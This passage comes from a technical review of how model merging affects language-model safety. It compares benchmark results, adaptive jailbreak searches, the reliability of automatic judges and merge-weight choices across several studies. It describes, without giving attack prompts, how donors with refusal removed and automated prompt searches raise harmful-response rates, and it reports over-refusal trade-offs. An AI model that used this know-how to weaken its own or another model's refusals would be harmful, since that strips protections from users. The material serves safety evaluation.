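On Qwen and Llama, only the donor with refusal removed raised the rate. On Mistral, which already answered almost half of the prompts, both donors raised it by about the same amount. Ma and colleagues conclude that merging in a harmless donor weakens alignment only when the starting model is weakly aligned.

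The last column suggests that part of Mistral's loss happened before the merge. With a single donor and a mixing weight of 1, task arithmetic adds the whole task vector, which reproduces the donor. The mathematics donor for Mistral therefore answered about 65% of the harmful prompts on its own, so its training had already weakened the model's refusals, as harmless fine-tuning often does. The model merged at λ = 0.6 showed nearly all of that loss.

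For the same starting model, donor and mixing weight, the four methods' scores never differed by more than 3.5 percentage points. This is limited evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because with one donor TIES has no signs to reconcile, and linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same calculation. Their scores still differed by up to 2.6 points, presumably because of rounding and other small variations, so much of the difference between methods could be noise. Merges of several donors, where the methods do differ, need their own tests.

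The mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama look safer than the models they started from, but Ma and colleagues found that this is largely an artefact of the scoring. The apparent improvement comes mostly from prompts that ask for copyrighted text. HarmBench's official method counts an answer to these prompts as a failure only if a program finds that it reproduces the protected text, whereas the two judges could class an answer as harmful because it tried to comply, even if the text was wrong. On the copyright prompts in a smaller sample, the judges classed 21% of the answers from the starting models and their mathematics merges as harmful, but the official check found no copying. SkillSafe-Bench also has no harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, so it can't show whether any remaining improvement is just over-refusal.

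### What an adaptive test adds

Ma and colleagues point out that earlier studies of merging and safety, including the best known, by Hammoud and others (2024), mostly relied on fixed prompts. They therefore picked 50 of the 400 prompts at random and ran an automated prompt search on selected merges, all made with task arithmetic. The table compares the harmful-response rates on those 50 prompts with and without the search.

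| Version | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, search | Llama, fixed | Llama, search | Mistral, fixed | Mistral, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 24% | 48% | 20% | 22% | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 38% | 8% | 6% | 54% | 58% |
| Mathematics, λ = 0.6 | 10% | 28% | 6% | 12% | 64% | 54% |
| Mathematics, λ = 1.0 | 12% | 36% | 4% | 10% | 58% | 56% |
| Refusal-removed, λ = 0.2 | 30% | 40% | 24% | 30% | 52% | 66% |
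| Refusal-removed, λ = 0.6 | 52% | 54% | 30% | 34% | 58% | 68% |
| Refusal-removed, λ = 1.0 | 66% | 58% | 42% | 34% | 68% | 60% |

Across the starting model and its three mathematics merges, the search raised the rate by an average of 20 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama. On all 400 fixed prompts, the mathematics merges of both models had scored about 10% or less at λ = 0.6, so a tester who didn't run the search would have thought them similarly safe. Without the copyright prompts, the average rise for Qwen's mathematics merges is larger, at 25 points, so those prompts don't explain the difference between the models.

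Some rates in the table are lower with the search than without it, which seems odd for an attack. This is probably because the test scored only the altered prompt, even when the model would have answered the original. A real attacker would use the original prompt if it worked, so the higher rate is the better estimate of the risk.

Qwen's mathematics merges inherited their weakness from the starting model, but a merge can also add weakness. When Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with another donor, which its developer had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, the rate under the search rose from 48% to 62%.

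The team then tried a second automated method, which was more effective. It succeeded on 66% to 76% of the prompts with Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% with Llama's. They also used it on three more starting models, for a total of six. The table shows those three next to the smaller Qwen model, and every merge uses a mixing weight of 0.6.

| Starting model | Fixed, before merging | Fixed, mathematics merge | Second method, before merging | Second method, mathematics merge | Second method, refusal-removed merge |
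|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% | 72% |

Gemma's results are the clearest evidence against relying on fixed prompts. It had the lowest fixed-prompt rate of the six models, yet the second method succeeded on well over half of the prompts, both before and after merging. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, resisted the second method until it was merged with a donor model whose refusal behavior had been removed.

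The two methods rank the models differently, however. The first succeeded on 4% of the prompts with Gemma's mathematics merge and 32% with Phi-4-mini's, the reverse of the order in the table. Ma and colleagues regard the first method's results as uninformative for comparing these models, because it works unevenly across model families. They may be right, but Phi-4-mini is still robust only to the second method. Results also depend heavily on the method for a single model. The unmerged Qwen2.5-7B answered 20%, 48% or 76% of the prompts under three kinds of automated search. An adaptive rate is therefore meaningful only if the method and the number of attempts are stated, and a tester who can run several methods should go by the worst result.

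Ma and colleagues had planned to report a general gap of more than 15 points between fixed and adaptive tests. The gaps turned out to be uneven, and they acknowledge that they then settled on a different claim, that fixed-prompt scores do not predict robustness. Six models are too few to show how often the two tests disagree, but a case like Gemma's is reason enough to run both when choosing a starting model. Ma and colleagues also propose a repair called SubSafe-Merge and a way to screen a donor by its weights, though they say testing the donor directly is more sensitive than the screen.

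### How far to trust the judges

All of these rates depend on automatic judges. To check theirs, Ma and colleagues labeled 100 answers by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts. The two-judge rule matched the human label on 84 of the answers. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the team also reports Cohen's κ, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

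A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two-judge rule had a κ of 0.66, HarmBench's classifier alone had 0.78, and Llama Guard alone had 0.42, because it classes too many answers as harmful. Requiring both judges to agree removes many of Llama Guard's false alarms but misses more harmful answers. People labeled 41 of the 100 answers harmful. Since the rule matched the human labels on 84 answers and had a κ of 0.66, it must have missed between 10 and 13 of those 41. The true harmful-response rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the tables.

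*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compares four automatic judges, including both used in SkillSafe-Bench, with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered prompts and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

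The two studies are compatible, because the second one used only answers that another automatic judge had classed as harmful. This left out refusals, which are easy to recognize and make up most of the answers in an ordinary test. Judges seem to be good at spotting refusals but poor at telling real help from text that merely looks like it. The answers that a judge classes as harmful are therefore the ones most worth having a person read. If a judge picks out 60 of 400 answers and a person confirms 45 of them, the rate of harmful answers is about 11% instead of 15%. Adaptive tests need this check most, since every attempt adds a chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly picks out 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts.

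Requiring several judges to agree removes errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that they share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous on several kinds of request and still disagreed with the human labels.

Merging can also change the style of a model's answers, which makes it harder to compare a merge with its starting model. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in style alone could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers from 25 models. The gap between the shares of answers that the two judges rated harmful varied by model, reaching 24 percentage points, and it varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral-7B. A merge could therefore seem safer than its starting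 model only because the judge handles its style differently.

Beyer and colleagues also show how such a bias can change a conclusion. In published results for two models from 2024, an automatic judge rated OpenAI's o1 as safe on about 88% of 313 harmful prompts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 79%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Human checks gave 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Beyer and colleagues recommend reading about 100 answers whenever a new method might change how a model writes. For a merge, it makes sense to read the same number of answers from the starting model and the merged one, including some that the judge classed as safe.

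### How many prompts are enough

Small samples can mislead even when the judge makes no errors. Under the search, Qwen's mathematics merge at λ = 0.6 gave harmful answers to 14 of 50 prompts, or 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 42%. Larger samples give narrower intervals, and a rate of 10% on 400 prompts has an interval of about 7% to 13%.

If a model refuses all 50 harmful prompts in a test, the result rules out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. A model that answers 5.8% of harmful prompts still has a 5% chance of refusing all 50, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts approximates this upper limit, which is 0.75% for no failures in 400.

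The most common formula for a confidence interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down here. With no failures, p is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the tester were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which Ma and colleagues used:

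[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets are repetitive. Beyer and colleagues found that HarmfulQA has 20 prompts that ask how to use cultural studies for various harmful purposes. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest, so they provide much less information than 20 unrelated prompts, and an interval calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

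Testing both models on the same prompts makes a comparison more precise, because the tester can count only the prompts where the result changed. Ma and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive results this way. For Qwen's mathematics merge at λ = 0.6, they counted eight prompts that the model answered harmfully only with the search and none that it answered harmfully only without it. The rates in their table imply nine, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the search had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. A tester can compare a starting model with its merge in the same way.

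Choosing the best of many merges by test score introduces a bias. If 20 merges have the same true rate of unsafe responses and each is tested on 50 prompts, the one with the lowest measured rate will look safer than it is. Testing the chosen merge again on new prompts removes this bias. The new prompts should also be absent from every donor's training data, since Beyer and colleagues warn that a model looks more robust than it is when tested on data similar to its safety training data. Public safety datasets such as WildJailbreak are used for both training and testing, so it is worth checking for them in each donor's model card, where one exists and lists the training data.

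## Choosing the models to merge and how much of each

Merging models involves choosing the donors, the model to subtract from them and the mixing weights. These choices can change how often the merged model answers harmful prompts by 15 percentage points or more, while barely changing its test scores in the donor's field. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these effects.

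### Two aligned models and two donors

The team merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with MAmmoTH2-7B, a model for mathematics and science. Each merge started from the aligned model, and the donor had more specialist knowledge but refused requests less often.

For the safety test, each model answered 1,733 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails dataset once each, using greedy decoding. Meta's Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The accuracy test used multiple-choice questions, on biology and medicine for the Llama pair and on science and mathematics for the Mistral pair. All figures in the table are percentages.

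| Model | Llama pair, safe answers | Llama pair, accuracy | Mistral pair, safe answers | Mistral pair, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 97.9 | 68.9 | 91.5 | 49.6 |
| Donor | 48.3 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 53.1 |
| TIES, grid search | 89.3 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 53.7 |
| TIES, search on domain data | 79.8 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 52.0 |
| TIES, search on domain data and refusals | 96.0 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
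| SLERP, grid search | 82.3 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 53.7 |
| SLERP, search on domain data | 86.0 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 52.9 |
| SLERP, search on domain data and refusals | 90.7 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 54.0 |

For TIES, the team ran a grid search over mixing weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and three levels of trimming, and reported the most accurate merge. In the other rows, an automatic search set the mixing weights and the method's other settings. Adding DARE to TIES changed the share of safe answers by at most one point.

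The merges of the Llama pair all scored between 73% and 75% in medicine, better than either parent, but the share of harmful prompts they answered safely ranged from 80% to 96%. Comparing them only on medical questions would have given no reason to choose the safest one. For the Mistral pair, even the best search produced a merge that answered only 78% of the harmful prompts safely, more than 13 points below the aligned parent.

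### Searching for mixing weights with refusals

The search that includes refusals treats safety as one more skill to preserve. It works as follows.

1. An uncensored variant of Llama 3 writes harmful questions on 14 topics, such as financial crime and self-harm. The team used a model of this kind because an aligned one might refuse to write them.
2. Every parent answers every question, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. A program keeps one refusal at random for each question and discards the questions that no parent refused.
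3. The donor writes questions in its own field, guided by three examples, and answers them itself.
4. The search program builds a merge with some set of mixing weights and computes how improbable the merge finds the collected answers.
5. The program repeats this with many sets of weights and moves towards those that give a low loss.

The team used 1,000 examples of each kind. The loss in step 4 has two parts:

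L(merge) = L(safety) + α · L(domain)

The search minimizes L(safety) + α·L(domain), where L(safety) is the merged model's average loss on the refusals, L(domain) is its average loss on the donor's answers, and α is the weight given to the domain loss. Suppose one candidate has a safety loss of 0.4 and a domain loss of 1.2, and another has a safety loss of 0.9 and a domain loss of 1.0. A search on domain data alone selects the second. With the team's value of α = 0.3, the totals are 0.76 and 1.20, so the search selects the first.

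Step 5 uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. In each round, it draws several sets of values at random, makes a merge from each, computes the losses and draws the next round's values close to the best ones. Each round has 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ candidates, where n is the number of values the search has to set, so a search over one mixing weight and one trimming level has six candidates per round. The search uses no gradient steps because it tunes only a handful of numbers. Each search took about 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

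Hammoud and colleagues also tried LM-Cocktail, a quicker method that needs no search. It averages the parents' weights, and gives each parent a share that depends on its own loss on the data:

λᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

Two parent models with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 get shares of 62% and 38% in the merge. Refusals in the data raise the loss of a parent that would have complied, which lowers its share. Adding refusals raised the rate of safe answers from 92.6% to 94.1% for the Llama pair and from 72.5% to 74.4% for the Mistral pair, with accuracy almost unchanged.

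These last gains are so small that they could be chance. When the team repeated the TIES search on the Llama pair with 200, 500 and 1,000 examples of each kind, 95.6%, 93.0% and 96.0% of answers were safe. There is no obvious reason for 500 examples to do worse than 200, so results probably vary by a few points from one search to the next. The gain from 79.8% to 96.0% is much larger than this variation.

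Changing α between 0 and 0.5 had little effect. Even at α = 0, when the search used only refusals, accuracy remained competitive. At α = 1 the share of safe answers fell to 88.9% and accuracy did not improve. Running the search for 200 steps instead of 100 raised the share of safe answers to 97.3% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

The search on domain data alone did worse than the grid search in most cases, sometimes on accuracy as well as safety. One reason may be that the donor generates the domain answers, so a merged model can achieve a lower loss by becoming more like the donor. The quality of the questions also matters. When the team replaced the donor's questions with real ones from medical benchmarks, the share of safe answers from the domain-only search on the Llama pair rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, even though its data contained no refusals. With refusals included, using real questions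 and prompts made almost no difference (96.2% against 96.0%).

### What the comparison leaves open

The method can preserve only what at least one parent model already has. If no model in the set refuses a harmful question, step 2 discards the question, so the search has no example of how to handle that kind of request. Hammoud and colleagues therefore recommend testing every model before merging, and leave merging without an aligned parent to later work. Their method also requires all the models to use the same chat template.

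The way the team selected merges also affects the comparison. They reported the merges with the highest domain accuracy, so one of the other eight settings in the TIES grid search may have scored above the reported 89.3% on safety while being almost as accurate. Part of the advantage of the search with refusals may come simply from considering safety when choosing a merge, which a person could also do by running a safety test on each point of the grid.

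The tests used fixed prompts, so they give little evidence of how the merged models would respond to a user who keeps trying. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) describes an attack designed for families of merged models and found that defenses built for single models gave only limited protection against it. Llama Guard 2 also selected the refusals for the search and then scored the finished merges, so its errors could affect both steps. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports a "small but important" set of failures in ordinary merges, often in answers that a toxicity classifier rated too mild to block.

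A search tuned on a thousand refusals might produce a model that refuses harmless requests, and the accuracy tests can't detect this. Merged medical models also need to express uncertainty appropriately. Song and Zheng describe transferring clinical expertise without weakening safety as an open problem.

### Merges that are less safe than all their parents

A merged model can be less safe than its least safe parent. Hammoud and colleagues merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with two mathematics models, MAmmoTH2 and WizardMath. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave safe answers to 91.6% of the prompts, MAmmoTH2 to 65.0% and WizardMath to 80.0%. In the table, ARC is a test of science questions and WinoGrande is a test of common sense.

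| Merge of three models | Safe answers | ARC | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES, grid search | 76.5% | 59.2% | 74.8% |
| TIES, search on domain data | 49.1% | 56.2% | 73.2% |
| TIES, search on domain data and refusals | 76.6% | 59.6% | 75.2% |
| DARE with TIES, grid search | 72.8% | 59.4% | 74.6% |
| DARE with TIES, search on domain data | 48.3% | 57.0% | 74.0% |
| DARE with TIES, search on domain data and refusals | 81.1% | 59.6% | 73.7% |

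Both searches on domain data produced merges that scored about 16 points below the least safe parent. Adding refusals to the data raised TIES only to the level of the grid search, but raised DARE with TIES to eight points above that level.

The team found the same thing in an existing public merge, mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, which combined seven Mistral models with DARE and had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. Its parents gave safe answers to between 61.8% and 93.0% of the prompts, with an average of 77.5%, while the merge gave safe answers to 53.0%. One example can't show how common this is, but it does mean that the parents' safety scores don't guarantee the merge's safety.

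### Whether the donors' ancestry explains the losses

Hammoud and colleagues attribute the losses to merging with less aligned models. The donor models' ancestry suggests a more specific explanation, but this is an interpretation of their results that they did not test.

Both donors in the two-model merges seem to come from pretrained models. The model card *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, by aaditya, lists the pretrained Meta-Llama-3-8B as the model the developers fine-tuned. They used a form of LoRA and a preference dataset, so this donor had some preference training of its own but did not inherit Meta's alignment. The card also tells users to apply Llama-3-Instruct's chat template, which could easily suggest that the donor descends from that model. For the other donor, the card for a later version, TIGER-Lab's *MAmmoTH2 7B Plus*, says that training started from the original Mistral model, most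 likely the pretrained one, though the card does not give the exact version.

Hammoud and colleagues used the aligned model as the reference when they computed task vectors. With a donor that never had that model's alignment, as the section on merging arithmetic showed, a merge at mixing weight λ keeps only 1 − λ of the alignment vector a. With two such donors, task arithmetic gives

P + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)a + λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂

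where P is the pretrained model and s₁ and s₂ are the changes from the donors' own training. If both mixing weights are 0.6, the coefficient of a is −0.2. The merge has then lost the whole alignment vector and gone slightly past the pretrained model in the opposite direction.

This dilution fits the Llama pair's results well. All the merges are between the two parents in safety, and a search that rewards refusals presumably finds settings that keep more of a. Dilution might also explain why a merge of three models could be less safe than any of them, if WizardMath also comes from the pretrained Mistral. But at least in its original form, TIES averages changes that agree in sign, so mixing weights up to 1 shouldn't push the coefficient of a below zero. Checking this explanation would require the mixing weights that the search found.

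*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* blended aligned models with pretrained ones. These blends show the effect of dilution alone, because no donor skill is involved, and their ToxiGen safety scores were close to the pretrained models' level of roughly 43% to 60%. By contrast, the mathematics donors that left refusals intact in SkillSafe-Bench had probably inherited the alignment, since they refused about as often as the aligned models.

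None of this rules out the simpler explanation that the donors' own training taught them to comply, which would also make the merges less safe. Repeating the Llama merge with the pretrained Llama 3 as the reference, and changing nothing else, would be a direct test. If dilution is the main cause, the merged model should regain most of the lost refusals.

### A donor that brings the refusals

Some merges have made models safer. In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) merged a general instruction model that lacked safety training with a donor trained only to refuse. They made the general model by fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 275,464 examples, after removing about 23,000 refusals from the data. They trained the donor from the same pretrained model on 66,161 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4. Then they subtracted the pretrained model's weights from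 the donor's and added the difference to the general model's weights.

With a mixing weight of 0.24, the average score on three safety tests rose from 50.3 to 89.3 out of 100, and the average on five general tests barely changed. The merged model answered 90.0% of the XSTest prompts that look harmful but are harmless, down from 99.2% before merging, or about 23 more refusals among 250 prompts.

When the team added safety, coding and science together, merging caused far less over-refusal than the usual alternatives, which are fine-tuning the general model further or retraining it from the beginning on all the data.

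| Way of adding the three skills | Safety score | Harmless look-alikes answered | Coding | Science | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 50.3 | 99.2% | 37.6 | 27.8 | 49.9 |
| Further fine-tuning | 99.8 | 16.0% | 58.2 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Retraining on all the data | 95.0 | 37.2% | 57.9 | 39.2 | 50.1 |
| Merging | 84.0 | 93.2% | 45.3 | 26.6 | 51.1 |

The merge refused fewer harmful prompts than the other two models, but it was the only one most people would want to use for ordinary questions. It also improved less at coding and lost the science skill entirely, apparently because the coding and safety donor models interfered with it. Using TIES or DARE changed the safety score by less than 1.5 points.

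The averages obscure some weaknesses. On HarmBench alone, the merge of all three skills scored 72, up from 44.2, so it still failed on more than a quarter of the harmful prompts. At the mixing weight chosen to best balance safety and general skills, the safety score reached about 95 and the general average barely changed. But within that general average, the AlpacaEval score for chat quality fell from 74.3 to 62.9, offset by a large gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

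Morrison and colleagues also compared task arithmetic with linear interpolation. This comes close to testing dilution, because only interpolation scales down the weight changes from the general model's training. Interpolation consistently lost much more of the general skills than task arithmetic did. The loss was mainly in following instructions, since the general model had few refusals to lose, but interpolation would scale down an alignment vector in the same way.

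The results of *Merge to Learn*, by Morrison and colleagues, are compatible with Hammoud's. In the merges by Hammoud and colleagues, the starting model supplied the refusals and the donor lacked them, so giving the donor more weight tended to make the merge less safe. In *Merge to Learn*, the donor supplied the refusals, so giving it more weight tended to make the merge safer. Morrison and colleagues did not test models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and most aligned models that people merge have had more preference training than theirs.

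### A critic model as the donor

A donor might also help indirectly, by making a model better at noticing harmful content. *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Gallego, 2024) averaged each of two instruction models from Mistral AI with a Prometheus 2 critic of the same size. The critics' developers had fine-tuned them from Mistral models to judge other models' answers. Gallego attacked the models with harmful AdvBench instructions wrapped in jailbreak prompts from internet forums. In the self-critique condition, the model criticizes its first answer and rewrites it before the user sees it.

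| Model | Harmful-response rate | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct merged with critic | 88% | 21% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70% | 10% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct merged with critic | 79% | 0% |

Merging alone did little for the smaller model and made the larger one less safe, although the paper describes the merged models as more robust even without rewriting. The improvement came from having the merged model review its own answers, which takes three rounds of text generation instead of one. Someone who downloads the merged weights and runs them normally gets none of this benefit.

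Gallego removed the overhead for the smaller model by training it on its own rewritten answers with DPO. With 468 harmful instructions, the harmful-response rate fell to 2%. The same training without the critic merge also reached 2%. The merge helped only on new jailbreak prompts, where the rate was 2% with it and 6% without it. Scores on general benchmarks did not fall, but those benchmarks don't include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a model trained to search its answers for harm could easily start flagging harmless ones.

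These results are hard to compare with those of Hammoud and colleagues, even though both studies used Llama Guard 2 and a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The forum prompts got past the unmerged Mistral model's safeguards 91% of the time, but the model gave safe answers to 91.5% of the plain BeaverTails prompts. Because it already failed on almost all the forum prompts, merging could not make it much less safe on them.

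### A benchmark that includes safety in the average

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a more controlled comparison. The researchers took four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and trained five donors from each of these eight models. They trained one donor in each set for safety, on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and one each for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multilingual skills. They merged each set with eight methods and divided the merged model's score in each field by the score of the donor trained for that field.

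Merged models kept more of their donors' skills when the donors were trained from an instruction-tuned model rather than a pretrained one. With task arithmetic, the Llama-3.2-3B merge retained 72.9% of the specialists' performance when built from the pretrained model and 93.9% when built from the instruction-tuned one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 84.8% and 90.0%. He et al. suggest that donors trained from an instruction-tuned model stay closer together because they share more of their training.

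The published scores average the five fields, so a high score doesn't show that safety survives merging. A merge that keeps all of its performance in four fields but only half of its safety also scores 90%. The setting also favors safety, because each merge includes a donor trained for it and the team chose most of the mixing weights using validation data that included safety prompts.

### Making the choices

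**Ancestry.** The first thing to find out about a donor is which model its developers trained it from, because that determines which model to subtract. A donor trained from the starting model causes no dilution, but it can still weaken what the starting model had learned. Morrison and colleagues trained their general model further on one skill, then added only part of the change. General skills fell more than with a donor trained from the pretrained model. They fell much less when the team mixed general examples into the science training, so a donor trained on narrow data is a risk even when its ancestry is right.

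A donor model's low safety score is a good reason to look for another donor with the same skill, but it is less useful for predicting the merged model's safety, as the seven-model merge showed. How to interpret the score also depends on which model the donor was trained from. A donor trained from the pretrained model may score badly only because nobody taught it to refuse, and it may do little harm to the merge if its task vector is computed by subtracting the pretrained weights. If a donor with the same score was trained from the aligned model, it has unlearned its refusals, and its task vector includes that change.

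Morrison and colleagues propose setting the mixing weight λ to the number of training examples for the new skill divided by the number used for the general model, which gave 0.24 for their safety donor and 0.57 for their coding donor. This is a sensible starting value, but few developers of aligned models publish how many examples they used. A study by He and colleagues found that smaller mixing weights preserve more of the starting model's knowledge. For a donor that lacks refusals, one can therefore start at 0.1 or 0.2 and raise λ only while the new skill keeps improving. A grid of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, like the one Hammoud and colleagues used for TIES, is too coarse to find the point where refusals begin to fail.

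**What to optimize.** Because accuracy varied so little among the merges of the Llama pair, a workable rule is to set a minimum safety score, such as the starting model's own, and take the most accurate merge that meets it. An automatic search should include both harmful prompts with refusals and harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, because a loss that rewards only refusals does not penalize over-refusal. The final safety test needs different prompts from the search and, if possible, a different judge.

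## Merging models trained for different parts of alignment

A developer may want to merge models that were each aligned towards a different goal, such as giving helpful answers or refusing harmful requests. When every parent comes from the same aligned model, averaging their weights keeps the inherited alignment at full strength but scales each parent's later weight changes down to its share of the average. The merged model can therefore lose what only one parent learned.

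### Averaging a model with its earlier self

The simplest merge of this kind averages a model's weights from before and after preference training to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities during that training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first taught it to follow instructions. Then they had it write several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process with the updated model. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension fell, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

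The team then averaged the weights of the models from before and after this preference training, giving the later model a share α. The average therefore keeps a fraction α of the training's weight changes. Changing α changes the balance between the reward and the older abilities without any new training.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging weights with stopping training early, penalizing weight changes, using LoRA, and training the model to keep its earlier output probabilities. Every method preserved other abilities but lowered the reward somewhat, and averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Averaging also did better on two of three benchmarks than mixing pretraining text into the training, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. They suspect that this was still too little text, since it was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

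Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different internal features, each of which sometimes fails, and the averaged model can use both sets. Averaging should help most in layers where the old and new tasks need similar features. Averaging only the lower layers did raise both the reward and the other scores. The team therefore developed a version of the method that gives each block of layers its own α and searches for the combination of values with the highest reward at a given alignment tax.

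The preference data covered helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a slightly lower reward could mean less helpful answers or more harmful ones. Anyone using this method to recover lost skills should run a refusal test at each α they consider.

### Separate rewards and repeated averaging

In 2023, Ramé and colleagues introduced Rewarded Soups, which averages the weights of models trained on different rewards. The developer trains one model per reward, each starting from the same SFT model, and then sets the balance between rewards by choosing how much each model contributes to the average. Changing the balance requires no further training, whereas training directly on a mixture of rewards takes a new run for each mixture. In experiments with LLaMA-7B, the averaged models earned rewards close to those of models trained directly on the mixtures.

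WARP, which Ramé and others at Google DeepMind published in 2024, averages policies (models in RL training) at three points in a cycle:

1. During RL, the KL penalty measures the distance from a running average of the policy's own recent weights, not from a fixed model.
2. After several separate RL runs, SLERP combines their task vectors.
3. The program moves the result part of the way back towards the model that the runs started from, and the next cycle begins there.

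SLERP makes a difference in the second step because it is applied to task vectors, which tend to be nearly perpendicular, rather than to whole models, which barely differ in direction. In tests on Gemma 7B, repeating the cycle gave higher rewards at the same KL divergence from the original model.

Neither result is much evidence about refusals. A high average reward means that the reward model gave the answers high scores, and it may give a fluent harmful answer a high score too.

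### How Cohere builds a model from experts

Song and Zheng write that merging has grown from a niche technique into a mainstream part of language model development. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 lists an improved version of WARP among its training methods, and Ai2 averaged two SFT runs for Olmo 3. The company Cohere relies on merging more heavily. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes the training of a 111-billion-weight model for businesses:

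1. Cohere fine-tunes the pretrained model to follow instructions.
2. From this model, it trains six experts with SFT. They specialize in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts.
3. It averages the six experts.
4. From the average, it trains six new experts with preference data or RL, and averages those.
5. It "polishes" the result with SFT on the best of four answers to each prompt, followed by alternating rounds of preference tuning and RL.

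Cohere's staff choose each expert's share of the merge by hand, giving more to an expert whose field is lagging and testing small variations. Cohere also tried SLERP and task arithmetic but found no significant improvement over linear averaging. The merged model lost an average of 1.8% of the experts' performance, with the largest drop in code, and most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's. Large changes to the shares moved the scores in a field by only 2% to 3%, but Cohere observed this at the 111-billion-parameter scale, and smaller models may be more sensitive.

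This loss is surprisingly small, since an equally weighted average would keep only a sixth of each expert's own change. One likely reason is that the experts' changes overlap, because Cohere adds a little data from the other fields to each expert's training. If each expert's change consists of a shared part c and its own part sᵢ, the average is c plus a sixth of each sᵢ, so whatever all six learn is kept in full. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic. If it is right, a developer can protect refusals by including some safety data in every donor's training as well as training a safety donor.

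Cohere found that experts could also reduce one another's performance when merged, sometimes only because their training data differed slightly in style or formatting. To find these conflicts, it built merges that left out one expert at a time and checked which scores improved. It concluded that consistency between the experts matters more than having the best expert in each field.

Cohere trains its safety expert on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. In the preference stage, Cohere uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the refusals and preference pairs for the helpful answers, weighting the two equally. It found that SFT made the model safe more efficiently, but that preference tuning was crucial for limiting over-refusal.

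The finished Command A gave safe answers to 70.4% of the prompts in Cohere's safety test. The company's previous model scored 30.2%, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 71.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.0%. Command A's rates by type of harm ranged from 61.2% for self-harm to 89.7% for violence and hate. Cohere says the overall score is the unweighted average of five categories, but the five published figures average 73.9%. The model refused 1.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 7.1% of a harder internal set.

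These safety scores come from the polished model, so they can't isolate the effect of merging on safety. The average loss of 1.8% can't either, since an average over many tests could include a large drop in one kind of refusal. Cohere warns that combining experts does not guarantee alignment with human preferences, and it credits the polishing stage with the biggest improvement in answering both safely and helpfully.

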